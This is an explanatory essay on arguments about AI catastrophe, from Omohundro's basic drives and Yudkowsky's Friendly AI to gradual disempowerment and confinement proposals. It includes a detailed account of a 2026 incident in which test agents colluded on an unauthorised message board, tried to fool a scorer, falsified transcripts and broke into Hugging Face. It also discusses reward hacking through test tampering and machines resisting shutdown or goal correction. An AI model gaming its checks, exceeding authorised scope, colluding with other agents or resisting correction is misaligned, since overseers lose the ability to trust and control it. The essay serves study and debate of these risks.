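Bostrom added the condition that the machine's intellectual advantage must give it the power to do this. In his rough ranking of the most likely causes of sudden extinction, he put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, just behind the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. There was very little evidence in 2002 for ranking either one.

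### Omohundro's basic drives

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a harmless-sounding goal could lead to dangerous behaviour. In March 2008 he told a conference in Memphis that a powerful enough chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless people designed it very carefully. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, assumes only that the robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Several subgoals then follow:

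- *Self-protection.* A robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess, so it will try to stay on.
- *Resources.* More computing power and energy would help it play better. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, adds that the robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors.
- *Keeping its goal.* If someone changed its goal to checkers, it would win fewer games of chess, so it will resist the change.
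- *Self-improvement.* A better algorithm pays off in every future game.

Nobody has to program these subgoals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind the talk, calls them "basic drives".

The argument depends on machines pursuing goals consistently, and Omohundro gave a reason to expect that they would. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, paying for each trip and never ending up better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent avoids such losses only if it acts as though it were maximising some *utility function*, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to find and remove its own inconsistencies.

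This argument is weaker than it looks, because a machine's preferences can be consistent without being ambitious. A machine whose overriding goal is to be switched off at six o'clock has consistent preferences but would never fight to survive. The drives to survive and acquire resources come from having a goal that more time and resources would help achieve. Omohundro thought almost all goals were like this. He may be right about the full range of possible goals, but developers can choose which ones to aim for.

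### Why the right goal might be harder to build

In a chapter drafted for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) warned that developers could easily miss their goals. He distinguished technical failure, in which the system does not work as its makers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which it works but they have built the wrong thing. For example, a developer might use photographs of smiling faces to train a machine to make people smile. A superintelligence with that goal might fill the solar system with microscopic smiley faces. The training would have gone well, because at that stage the machine could get more smiles only by making people happy.

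Yudkowsky thought harmful systems would be easier to build than friendly ones. Both require the same advances in machine intelligence. A friendly system must also have goals that fit what people value, and must keep those goals every time it rewrites itself. A harmful system can have almost any goals and doesn't need to keep them.

If a good future depends on 50 separate things, and developers have a 98 percent chance of getting each one right, they have only about a 36 percent chance of getting all 50 right.

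The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that any one of them is fatal. Neither assumption seems likely to hold for today's AI models, which learn about human values together, from an enormous amount of human writing. Also, most bridges stand even though it is easier to build one that falls, because engineers work hard at it and have studied past collapses. Yudkowsky's asymmetry is most worrying if nobody gets to study the first catastrophic AI failure.

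### Three plans and a test score

An error in a goal can stay harmless until a machine becomes capable enough to exploit it. Suppose a developer asks an AI system to repair a faulty program by choosing the plan that gets the highest score on an automatic test. The table shows three possible plans and what each is really worth to the developer.

| Plan | Value to the developer | Test score |
|---|---|---|
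| Fix the fault honestly | 10 | 10 |
| Fix part of it | 6 | 8 |
| Tamper with the test | −50 | 100 |

A weak system finds only the first two plans and picks the honest fix, which is also what the developer wants. The test scores the partial fix slightly too high, but not by enough to change the choice, so the developer has good reason to trust the test. A stronger system with the same goal finds and picks the third plan because it searches further, into cases where the test no longer tracks what the developer wants.

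The developer could deduct points for tampering. If the developer catches half of all tampering, the penalty must exceed 180 points for an honest fix to score better on average. If a more capable system's tampering goes undetected nine times out of ten, the penalty must exceed 900 points.

This example also shows one of Omohundro's drives. If the developer repairs the test, the stronger system's best available score falls from 100 to 10. Preventing the repair is therefore worth up to 90 points, even though nobody designed the system to resist correction.

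Omohundro described a similar case, in which a chess robot meant to maximize its counter of games won can raise the counter without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world, but they can only train a system on what they can measure. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well on the measure without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case from about a decade ago, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

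The numbers in the table are invented, and the example assumes a system whose only goal is a high score. Real AI models mostly pick up habits that earned high scores in training, and honesty can be one of them. The example shows that a test that is good enough for a weaker system can become dangerous when the system is more capable. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

### Would a superintelligence know what people meant?

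One common objection is that a machine intelligent enough to take apart the solar system would understand that nobody wanted it to. The psychologist Steven Pinker considers such scenarios self-refuting because they require a machine that is brilliant in every other way but cannot understand a simple request.

This argument works well against some of the older examples. Wiener drew on folk tales in which magic grants wishes literally. In one, a father uses a talisman to wish for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Today's language models rarely interpret requests that way, because they have learned from human writing what people usually mean and can generally infer the intent of a vague request. Literal misunderstanding therefore seems less likely to cause a disaster than it did in 1960 or 2002.

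But the stronger system in the table could understand the developer perfectly. It could know that tampering is worth −50 to the developer and still choose it, because it picks plans by their scores. People also act against purposes they understand. The human sex drive evolved because it led to children, and people who know this still use contraception. Bostrom later gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

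Even if there are moral truths, it is doubtful that intelligence would be enough to make a machine act on them. Some philosophers would argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover these truths and act accordingly, but plenty of intelligent people do things they sincerely believe are wrong. Even if intelligence did eventually bring good goals, a machine might become able to do great harm before it developed them.

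The orthogonality thesis is also limited, since it is only the claim that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible. Developers can try to make a machine's goal depend on what people meant. If they succeed, the machine's understanding of what people meant would make it safer. Pinker's side would need to show that training produces systems that do what their developers intended even when other behavior would score higher. Yudkowsky's side would need to show that the failures survive serious attempts to remove them and still happen in more capable systems.

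### Do machines need a will to power?

Pinker also argues that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Tyrants exist because of how natural selection shaped human brains, and nobody has to build a machine that way. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made much the same argument with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019).

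They are right that intelligence and ambition are different, and their criticism applies to part of Wiener's essay. He compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and argued that a slave cannot be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. But the slaves were human and wanted to live their own lives, while a bottle factory could ruin its owner without having any such wishes.

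Omohundro's argument applies even to a machine that doesn't enjoy power or fear death. An article in Scientific American uses the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) is one of several critical replies to Omohundro. Chess programs have played better than any human for many years, yet none has tried to stop anyone from switching it off. An ordinary chess program searches only through legal moves, and switching off a computer isn't one of them, so the program's goal gives it no reason to protect its plug. Omohundro's robot is different because it plans in the real world, which contains both the plug and the person reaching for it. This is a good reason not to fear a system that works inside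 a closed game, but it is less reassuring about the AI agents of 2026, which write and run their own programs on networked computers.

LeCun has also argued that engineers would build safeguards into a machine's objectives and correct bad behaviour as it appeared. This could work if the early failures are small and visible. But people can get a safeguard wrong in the same way as any other purpose they give a machine. LeCun's side has to show that safeguards still work when a system finds plans its designers never thought of, and Omohundro's that real systems pursue their goals persistently enough for his subgoals to appear.

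### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack. The test, called ExploitGym, gave each AI agent a piece of software with a flaw and asked it to use that flaw to retrieve secret data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. Instead, many found a way to communicate, and some went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

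METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

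Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to get the correct flags without using the intended flaw. But they believed an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

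METR inferred these motives from the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. The table covers 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
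| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model did this sorting, and METR did not have time to check it in detail.

The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI notes that the effort did not improve their scores.

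The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

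### What the investigators could see

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, which they estimate covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. The record is unusually detailed but has gaps. OpenAI chose the dates they could study, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was left out except where noted in the report. One commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that OpenAI should instead give investigators the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

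The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. METR found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

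### How far the case supports the older argument

The incident closely resembles the three-plan example. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could exploit a flaw, but the agents pursued a passing score, and when the task was difficult enough, they did so in ways that didn't serve OpenAI's purpose. The incident is also strong evidence that understanding instructions is not enough to ensure that an agent follows them, since agents wrote down what the user had authorised and then went beyond it.

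OpenAI was in much the same position as Wiener's factory owner, because it could have stopped the test at any time but did not know it needed to. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on the 13th. OpenAI's own alarm came only on the 19th. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for each other in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know how much those messages mattered. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. For this reason, Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* attributes the incident more to people's failure to watch the agents than to the agents' abilities. This reasonably explains why nobody stopped the attack, but it does not explain why hundreds of agents joined it.

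The evidence for Omohundro's drives is mixed. Two-thirds of the sampled agents wanted infrastructure or login details that might be useful later, much as he predicted. Self-protection was much less evident, and some agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs because the results would help the others. One of them still had a large budget but believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing, so it concluded that the sacrifice was "rational".

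Habits learned in training explain the agents' behaviour better than a single goal pursued with perfect consistency. Omohundro could reply that survival is only a means to an end, and that these agents had little left to survive for. But an agent that cared only about its own score would not have spent days helping strangers with other tasks. OpenAI thinks the agents' communication grew out of training to work together. It also found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded cheating, which became more common during the run.

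LeCun's confidence in engineering also has some support. OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, and found that these ordinary measures could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But with tens of thousands of agents, a rare failure can still happen, and a single agent made two of the discoveries that made the Hugging Face break-in possible.

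The incident was far from a catastrophe. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but the attack did not affect OpenAI's customers, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, said in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that nobody had intended the attack and it had still caused real harm. He is right on both points, but companies recover from this kind of harm. The agents were also working on a hacking test with reduced safeguards, which made them more likely to turn to hacking than an agent that books flights would be.

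Above all, people could still stop the agents. Hugging Face revoked their access, and OpenAI shut down the tests and locked away the research model. Bostrom's scenario requires a machine powerful enough to carry on after people have noticed, and nothing in July tested that. Greater intelligence would not necessarily have made things worse, either. An agent that had correctly guessed how the scorer worked could have submitted its flag on the first evening and left Hugging Face alone.

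The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, but all the cases METR found were small, obvious tests meant to deceive the scorer. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases. Investigators could reconstruct so much because the agents wrote down what they were doing and why, and a more capable system that wanted to mislead them might not leave such a record.

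## Could people lose control without being attacked?

People could lose control of machines even if no machine attacked them or had a harmful goal. This could happen if people came to rely on the machines so heavily that switching them off would do more damage than leaving them on. OpenAI was able to shut down its agents in July 2026 because nothing important depended on them.

### Drifting into dependence

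Theodore Kaczynski made this argument in the passage that Kurzweil quoted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and that so troubled Joy. Kaczynski starts by supposing that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people. He does not expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it. Instead, people drift into dependence:

1. Machines make better decisions than people, so people let them make more and more decisions.
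2. Society grows so complex that people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running.
3. People then depend on the machines so completely that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

Joy condemned Kaczynski's bombings, but he saw some merit in the argument and thought that calling its author a Luddite did not answer it.

Suppose a power company lets software balance its grid. In the first year, the engineers who used to do this still work in the control room and could take over within minutes. Twenty years later they have retired, and the grid includes thousands of solar farms and batteries that only the software can coordinate. The company never decided to give up manual control, but each year it saved money by not training spare operators, which was sensible because the software worked.

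It is less certain that dependence leads to loss of control. A city can't do without electricity for a month either, but its government can still replace the grid's managers or order a different system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of civilisational risks, accepts that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back, though they might still be numerous and prosperous. Kaczynski's argument therefore needs another premise, that people could no longer tell whether the machines were running things well, or could not replace them if they weren't. This is already partly true of a company whose staff need AI to check its AI.

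### An elite that no longer needs anyone

Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people stayed in control of the machines. Ordinary people might control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. He thought this was already true in his own time, but that better techniques would give the elite more control and automation would end its need for other people's work.

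Kaczynski thought a ruthless elite might exterminate everybody else, and a humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A soft-hearted elite would meet everyone's physical needs, provide wholesome hobbies and give "treatment" to anyone who was dissatisfied. He thought people in such a society might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

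Machines that always obeyed their owners would not prevent this loss of control, and might make it easier. Rulers today need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Vinge credits Drexler with the remark that governments with advanced enough nanotechnology might decide they no longer need citizens.

But having no need for people is not a reason to harm them. Rich countries support millions of pensioners whose work they don't need. Kaczynski also treats the elite as a single group with a single plan, but rival factions might compete for popular support. His argument is more convincing as a warning that most people would depend on the elite's goodwill because they would have nothing left to bargain with.

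### Moravec's marsupials

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thought ordinary market competition could be enough to displace people. In a passage that Joy quotes from *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), he compares humans to the marsupials that lived in South America when the sea still separated it from North America. After the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals from the north, with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems, took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all of them. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live.

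Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with no work is the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, as long as each specialises in what it gives up least to do. Suppose a machine can either earn 1,000 units a day designing engines or clean 50 offices, while a person can clean one office a day. Each office the machine cleans costs its owner 20 units in lost design earnings, so the owner will pay a person up to 20 units to clean it. If owners compete for cleaners, a day of human labour sells for about 20 units, even though the machine cleans 50 times as fast.

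At first, the land, food and energy that a person needs cost 10 units a day. Then machine industry becomes able to earn 40 units a day from the same resources and bids their price up to 40.

| Units per day | Before the bidding | After the bidding | After, with a payment from taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Payment from taxes | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Cost of staying alive | 10 | 40 | 40 |
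| Left over | 10 | −20 | 0 |

Comparative advantage still holds after the bidding. The person has a job and both sides gain from it, but the wage now covers only half of what the person needs. Gains from trade don't guarantee a living wage. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

The example assumes that machines bid up the price of land at least as fast as they make food and energy cheaper. Moravec himself expected prices to fall in *The Age of Robots* (1993), where the problem was lost income. People who provide services can earn a living because farm and factory workers buy from them. If robots take over farming and manufacturing, the money that service workers spend on goods no longer returns to them, because robots don't buy services. In what he called the ridiculous extreme, robots would fill warehouses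 with essential goods that nobody could afford. Both versions are bad for people who have only their labour to sell.

Shorter working hours helped spread the benefits of earlier automation, but Moravec thought this could not continue forever, because the average working day would eventually have to shrink to almost nothing. Instead, he expected people to use their votes to make governments tax the robot industries and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries.

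In the example, a payment of 20 units a day closes the gap. If machine industry produced 1,000 units a day for every person alive, a 2 percent tax would cover that payment. People would find it harder to keep enough power to collect the tax. Moravec expected communities that taxed too heavily to drive companies away. He also thought the vote would be one of the few advantages people still had, and saw no reason to extend it to robots. Voters could require companies to build the law into their machines' basic motives, so that the machines would have no desire to cheat.

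But he also predicted that companies would compete for customers by modelling human psychology in ever greater detail, until superintelligent machines manipulated people "like adults redirecting toddlers". This weakens his plan, because it relies on those same people, as voters, to defend the tax and notice when companies get around the rules.

### Worse than extinction, or worthy heirs?

Thinking about the different ways people treat animals led Vinge to doubt that extinction would be the most frightening outcome. He imagined roughly human-level minds serving inside larger systems. Some might only process signals, while others might be very like people, except for a one-sided dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. Even if none were flesh and blood, they might be the closest thing to humans that remained.

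Whether this would be worse than extinction depends largely on whether such minds could suffer, which nobody knows. Moravec was less troubled by servitude, because keeping a human enslaved takes force and indoctrination, whereas he thought engineers could build a robot to enjoy the role. Vinge placed some hope in a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He admitted it was hard to explain what a superior mind would gain by following it.

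Some researchers welcomed the idea of machine successors. In *Robot*, Moravec called intelligent machines that learn our skills and share our values "children of our minds", and thought we would want them to surpass us. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the same comparison when he answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) with "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace worn-out organs, then parts of their brains, and eventually everything, so he saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them".

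Minsky's argument is strongest for people who change gradually and by choice. A machine built from scratch is an heir only if it carries on something people value, and Moravec assumes shared values. Joy did not accept even the gradual version. He thought a robotic existence would be unlike a human one in any sense we understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". Vinge was more hopeful about merging with machines, but he still wondered how much kinship a mind that had grown for thousands of years could feel with the person it started as.

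Many people may also not want heirs of this kind. When Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. This worried him, and his scientist friends mostly wanted more centuries to work in. But if a transition replaces everybody, the enthusiasm of scientists is not enough to make it humanity's choice.

The disagreement affects what counts as an existential disaster. Bostrom's 2002 definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. Under that definition, the end of the human species might not be an existential disaster if its successors flourished. A permanent, comfortable retirement for humanity might be one. Someone who thinks human beings matter for their own sake will judge both cases differently.

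### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed recent version of the argument is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It argues that people could lose their influence over society through small, steady improvements in AI, even if no AI system ever tried to take power. Societies look after people partly because they need people to work, make decisions, create culture and staff the government. As AI becomes more competitive in each role, the economy, culture and the state lose a practical reason to serve human interests.

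In the economy, companies replace workers and then managers with AI, because a firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. People's spending and choices gradually have less effect on what the economy produces. In culture, AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, and may become their companions. Ideas have always competed for attention, but only people could pass them on, which made it harder for the most harmful ones to spread. AI systems could keep an idea circulating even if it harmed everyone who believed it.

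A state has less reason to consider its citizens' interests when it no longer needs their labour. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep people healthy and employed, and one that relies on human police and soldiers has to worry that they might refuse an order. If it can tax AI companies and automate enforcement, both pressures weaken. It might then run very efficiently while giving people little say in government.

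These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of the money can pay for lobbying and media that favour further automation, and a friendly government can then remove rules that require human involvement. Kulveit and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as Kaczynski, but they explain why institutions might push people towards dependence even if many of them disliked it.

The process could begin well before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of how people use AI models, points out that workers will probably first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Suppose such a team works faster than people without AI, but its output reflects the team's own values less faithfully. If speed wins contracts, these teams will take over important work, and the values behind that work will drift even though a person is still nominally in charge of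 each team.

### Owners, voters and personal assistants

People who lose their wages do not necessarily lose their income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to the 2025 paper, points out that some people will still own capital, which will by default earn them a great deal. In the office-cleaning example, somebody who owns enough land to live on can stay there whatever the machines bid. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole must become poor. It applies much less to people who own nothing, and the reply acknowledges that only a small fraction of humans would own the capital. A world in which a few owners keep control looks like Kaczynski's second scenario.

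Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. This is already true, but a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage. Someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state pension has no fallback, so a single change in the law could leave them with nothing.

If people keep their formal authority over governments and companies, they could, in principle, change the law back as soon as they see where events are heading, and AI advisers could help them see it sooner. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, a paper from March 2026, argues that people can keep the vote and still lose most of their influence. Public debate looks slow and wasteful beside AI, so institutions delegate more decisions to it. People then get less practice at governing and become less able to challenge what the systems decide.

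Britain's monarchy shows that formal authority can outlast real power. The tax office still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say over how much it collects or how the government spends it. However, British monarchs lost their power partly through open conflict. Charles I was executed after fighting a war against Parliament, and James II was deposed. If AI systems or their owners had to win similar struggles, people would have clear warnings and chances to resist, and the change would look more like an ordinary seizure of power than a gradual drift.

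Another proposal is to give everyone a personal AI system that loyally represents their interests. Jan Kulveit, the 2025 paper's first author, replied in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that companies and states would have representatives too, and could afford better ones. A person who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but can sometimes outsmart them because they are still human. A cheap AI model might have no such chance against the most powerful one available. A company can also design its systems to share information and follow one strategy, while millions of personal assistants would work for people who want different things.

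Kulveit admits that it is unclear how much an advantage in intelligence helps in a negotiation. It might matter little in a simple dispute that a cheap model already understands completely, and a great deal in drafting a thousand-page contract. He thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state whose purpose is to strengthen its citizens. People would therefore still have to keep control of the state.

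### Would people really let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios in general for leaving out opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that they include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down. Their societies slide towards catastrophe without much resistance, which is not how people have usually behaved. He cites the military historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could cause political upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before the technology arrives.

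Any forecast that simply extends present trends has a serious weakness, because people may oppose those trends. But they have to do so while they still have leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it works best before automation has replaced them. Opponents also have to agree on what they oppose, which is harder when each new use of AI helps somebody. Conflict can also go badly. Jedlička argues that it increases the number of possible futures, without claiming that it makes the future safe.

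By November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams. He urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. He also said that companies should build technology that gives everyone more agency, which would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

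Some of Wang's critics thought he was worried about the wrong danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the risk lay with the people who control the technology. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's post but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop.

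## Can superhuman intelligence be made safe?

Handing power to machines would be less alarming if people knew how to build machines that reliably looked after humans. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015) surveys proposals for reducing the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people at most intellectual work. Some proposals constrain the machine from outside, while others aim to design it with no harmful goals. The survey also covers changes to society, such as regulating AI research, abandoning it, or improving people's minds so that they can keep up.

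### Rules and confinement

Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened humanity's position, but he thought people could still use them. As Vinge describes the proposal, people would physically confine the machines or build rules into them, then examine the results before using them.

Confining a superhuman machine works best when its answers are much easier to check than to find. Someone who asks the machine for a mathematical proof doesn't have to trust it, because a simple program can check every step. But a new vaccine takes months of trials to check, and nobody can fully test a plan for reforming a country's banks without carrying it out. The machine's owners could limit it to questions whose answers they can check, but they would then give up much of what they built it for.

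Vinge argued that physical confinement would not last if the machine thought a million times faster than its guards. He also doubted that built-in rules, such as the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, would work. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

Dario Amodei gave some evidence for this second reply in a public letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their models as more permissive. The company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant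 part of a lead of several months. He was defending the company's safety record, so he had a reason to stress how much its precautions had set the company back.

But Anthropic did accept those drawbacks, and some restrictions make a product more attractive, such as requiring a programming agent to ask before it deletes files. Vinge's reply is strongest for rules that inconvenience customers to protect strangers, like the biology filters. A customer who only wants quick answers gains little from these filters and can switch to a competitor.

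Drexler's proposal is the closest of the early ones to what AI companies do now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers isolating models during training and testing, blocking certain actions, reviewing code changes and monitoring what models do inside the company. These measures can fail for ordinary reasons, even when the models are not superhuman, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests, because an outside firm had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

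### Goals that survive a rewrite

Yudkowsky wanted *Friendly AI*, a machine whose own goals are good for people, so that it would be safe even if nobody could confine it. Because nobody can write down everything people value, he proposed in 2004 that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, an idea he called *coherent extrapolated volition*.

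A machine that improves itself also has to keep its good goals. Yudkowsky liked to use Gandhi as an example of why it would try to. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't now want anyone to die. Similarly, a machine that cares about people would reject a redesign that it expected would make it stop caring. The same drive makes Omohundro's chess robot resist a switch to checkers, but here it benefits people.

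A machine that tries to preserve its goal as it rewrites itself may still fail, because it has to predict how a more capable successor will behave. If it predicts wrongly and the goal changes, the successor will judge further changes by the new goal and have no reason to restore the original. The table shows the chance that a goal survives every rewrite if each one carries the same independent risk of damaging it.

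| Chance that the goal survives one rewrite | 10 rewrites | 100 rewrites | 1,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This may be too pessimistic, because a machine could keep its earlier versions running to check the later ones. But it would be hard to show by ordinary testing that a rewrite was 99.99 percent reliable, so Yudkowsky hoped the machine could prove mathematically that each change was safe.

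*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a difficulty in designing a machine that builds safe successors. Suppose that a machine acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and that its task is to build a successor that follows the same policy. It must first prove that whatever the successor proves is true. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a consistent system of proof that includes basic arithmetic can't prove this about itself in general, so the machine can't prove it about a successor that uses the same system. The successor could use a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. The paper offers partial ways around the problem but does not solve it.

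A more practical objection is that a machine that protects its goals from change will also resist its developers' attempts to correct a mistake in them. Friendly AI therefore needs either goals that are right from the start or goals that include accepting correction.

Today's AI models don't fit the plan well, because developers train a network of billions of numbers and nobody can point to the ones that contain its goals, let alone prove anything about them. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and it looks to government policy to prevent this. Yudkowsky, who invented the concept of Friendly AI, co-wrote the paper, so he doesn't think anyone is ready to build such a system.

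Developers still try to give their models good values, now mostly by training them on examples and ratings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks they have done fairly well so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that choosing between the extrapolated wishes of Claude 3 Opus, an older model, and those of an average person would be a close call, but that he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future models.

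### Improving people instead

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that people would put AI into their own bodies and brains, for example with microscopic robots that communicate with neurons. He hoped that there would then be no separate machines to control. The most capable minds would have grown out of human ones, and he expected them to reflect human values because they would be us.

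Vinge had earlier proposed something similar, which he called *intelligence amplification*. He expected it to be easier than AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of making a human mind, while AI researchers must work out what a mind is before building one. He counted anything that improves people's access to information as intelligence amplification, and thought that someone with a PhD and a good computer could already get full marks on any written intelligence test of 1993. He suggested projects ranging from human-computer teams at chess tournaments to a link with the optic nerve that might carry about a million bits per second.

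Vinge had hoped that some of these projects would be clearly safer than AI, but concluded only that they might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite", and he worried that its members would keep their evolved aggression. A machine built from scratch would not inherit that aggression, so it might turn out kinder than an enhanced person.

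These doubts also weaken Kurzweil's argument, because human values include those of murderers. Kaczynski had an entirely human mind, and greater intelligence would have made him more dangerous. Merging with machines could still prevent a disaster caused by a nonhuman intelligence that has no idea what people care about, but it would not stop people who know what others care about and disregard it.

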